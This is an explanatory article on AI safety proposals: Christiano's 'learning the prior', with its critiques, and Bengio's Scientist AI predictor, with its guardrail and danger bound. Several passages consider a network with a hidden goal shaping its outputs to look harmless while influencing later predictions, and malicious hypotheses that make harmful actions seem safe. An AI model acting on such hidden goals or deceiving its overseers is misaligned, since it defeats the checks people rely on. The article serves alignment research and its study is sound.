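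The result depends on the search finding the third text, because a sensible prior can't favor a good explanation that the search never finds. With only the first two texts to choose from, the snow rule would win after 200 photographs, with a score of −28.1 against −32.4.

After choosing the text Z, people use it to label a random sample of the new photographs. A network learns to imitate those labels and then labels the rest. The network only has to generalise from a random sample to other photographs from the same set, while people use Z to account for the change from winter to summer.

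A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out a gap in this last step. Suppose a network trains on N answers and then has to give 10N more. It could give a catastrophic answer with probability 1/(10N) each time. For large N, it would have about a 90% chance of giving no catastrophic answers during training and a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that his method guarantees only good average performance and that rare failures need a separate solution. He thought the method would at least help people recognise bad answers.

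### A text too large to read

A few pages of notes might be enough to identify dog breeds, but a text containing everything a powerful network learns would be enormous. Christiano imagined a library, or a text trillions of words long that another network would supply one word at a time. People would see only small parts of it. For instance, two AI systems could debate what the text implied about a question, each quoting the passages that supported its case.

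This might work for answering a question, which may depend on only a few passages. It is less clear how people could judge the plausibility of the whole text. If it contained 1,000 independent statements, each with a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be about 1 in 23,000. Real statements aren't independent, so a judge would also need to know how they are related.

*Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show that checking statements in pairs can miss a contradiction. Suppose three statements say that the result is "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "1 or 4". Any two of them are both true only if the result is 1, so each pair has probability 1/4, and so do all three together. If the third statement is changed to "2 or 3", each pair still has probability 1/4, but the three can't all be true. A judge who saw only pairs could not tell the consistent set of statements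 from the contradictory one.

The researcher Geoffrey Irving hoped that larger but still manageable groups of statements might be enough, but he also explained why their size may have no natural limit. A language model can turn a sentence about huskies into one about tomatoes through a long series of small changes. Each sentence is closely related to many of its neighbours, so there is no obvious place to divide them into independent groups.

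Another problem is that the search for Z starts from the prior that Z is supposed to replace. Ordinary networks would help find the text and imitate people's judgements about it. A commenter on Christiano's post asked how this could produce a prior known to be safe. If a process inside the original network had the goal of influencing later predictions, shaping Z and making it look harmless would serve that goal. The method rewards a network for generalising as people do, but this doesn't ensure that the network has no other goal.

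Barnes said in 2021 that nobody had a version that seemed likely to work, although she thought the direction was right. Around the same time, Christiano moved away from the idea of a huge text supplied by another network. He now expected that Z would have to be about as large as a network and look a lot like its weights, in which case the proposal might only restate the original problem. Irving also thought in 2022 that the search would probably end with the weights themselves as Z.

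The proposal then comes close to interpretability research, which tries to turn what a trained network has learned into something people can understand. In Barnes's own comparison, interpretability extracts knowledge from a network after training it, while the proposal searches directly for knowledge in a form people can read. The review leaves open whether to keep working on the details of learning the prior or to concentrate on interpretability.

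### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a system called Scientist AI. It starts with an explicit prior over theories of the world and answers questions from the resulting predictive distribution. That distribution averages over too many theories to compute exactly, so a neural network learns to approximate it.

Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, released a more detailed design in July 2026. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues define a theory as a program that describes how each fact about the world depends on others. Every such program has a positive prior probability. They want the prior to be broad and neutral and suggest favouring short descriptions, much as Solomonoff did, but they don't specify an exact prior. They also assume that at least one program in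 the class is correct, because the class includes anything people can express in language, mathematics or code.

The design separates facts from reports to address Christiano's worry about answers that merely look good. Measurements and proofs enter the dataset as facts, while most other material enters as a record that somebody said something. For example, the data might record that the Flat Earth Society said the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that a user could then ask whether it will rain in Montreal on a certain day and get the probability of rain, rather than a prediction of what people would say about it.

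Whether this works for uncheckable questions depends on which explanations the prior favours. Bengio and colleagues expect it to favour theories about facts, because one fact can explain many people's statements. For instance, the fact that a drug works helps explain reports by doctors, patients and journalists in several languages. Christiano feared that a model of what people find convincing might be simpler than a model of the truth. Both arguments rely on simplicity, and no experiment has yet shown which is right for uncheckable questions. Bengio and colleagues say that developers of any real system should test whether its prior favours theories about facts.

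Under a separate rule, developers must not train the network with rewards for what happens after somebody uses its predictions, so it has no incentive to influence the world through them. The network can still predict the effects of releasing an answer. Before the system answers a question, a guardrail compares the predicted risk of harm from answering with the risk from not answering. If answering adds too much risk, the system withholds the prediction.

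The main result of the 2026 paper is a bound on how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would add too much risk even behind the guardrail:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

If untrained networks are grouped by how far their predictions are from the correct posterior, R is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any group. C is the most that training can multiply that fraction within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

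The theorem follows easily from these definitions, so the question is whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues concede that nobody can calculate either directly in practice. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to make 10,000 separate errors. If each had an independent 1% chance, the chance of making them all would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They say this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

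But Christiano's argument calls the independence assumption into question, because a single hidden process could cause all 10,000 errors. If large networks share the bias towards simple functions found in small ones, a rule that takes 200 bits to describe might have a probability of around 10⁻⁶⁰, however many errors it causes. That is still very small, but it is far larger than 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, and training could increase it if the rule also helped the network to predict. The explicit prior over theories doesn't remove the network's own prior, which affects how the network falls short of the ideal.

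The paper is purely theoretical. LawZero's research page also describes an experiment in which existing language models could often tell when researchers had disturbed their internal activity, but the experiment did not test a Scientist AI predictor. Bengio and colleagues say that the predictor should not start from an ordinary pretrained language model, though they think experiments that start from one could provide useful evidence.

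### Objections to its prior

A critic of the 2025 version asked which language would determine the length of a theory. This is the same problem as choosing a universal machine, and calling the prior neutral doesn't solve it. The 2026 paper's formal definition of training that ignores consequences also depends on the prior. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could deliberately design a prior whose posterior led to harm, but they exclude this case from their analysis.

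They do reply to the worry about malicious reasoners. A posterior can include a theory about a malicious agent without being a malicious agent itself, just as a historian can describe a liar without lying. If such a theory became probable, people could find it by asking the predictor for explanations. The theory would also raise the predicted risk of harm, which would make the guardrail more cautious.

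This is a good answer when the theory predicts the villain's harmful actions. It is weaker against Christiano's aliens, whose hypothesis would predict that a harmful action was safe. The theorem measures danger using the ideal posterior, so if the aliens' hypothesis dominated that posterior, a predictor that matched the posterior perfectly would count as safe. People might still notice the strange hypothesis in the explanations, but Bengio and colleagues accept that their theorems don't show whether the posterior captures the relevant dangers.

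*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises a different objection, that a system can't learn what causes what from data alone if it never acts. Suppose a predictor has many records of barometers falling before storms. The records fit the theory that low pressure causes both events, but also the theory that falling barometers cause storms. If the records fit both theories equally well, only the prior favours one over the other. Somebody could distinguish the theories by moving a barometer's needle by hand.

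A commenter replied that a predictor can learn a great deal from the fact that causes usually come before effects and from the causal language people use. It can also learn from reports of other people's experiments. But for an action nobody has tried, it would have to rely on evidence from similar actions and on its prior.
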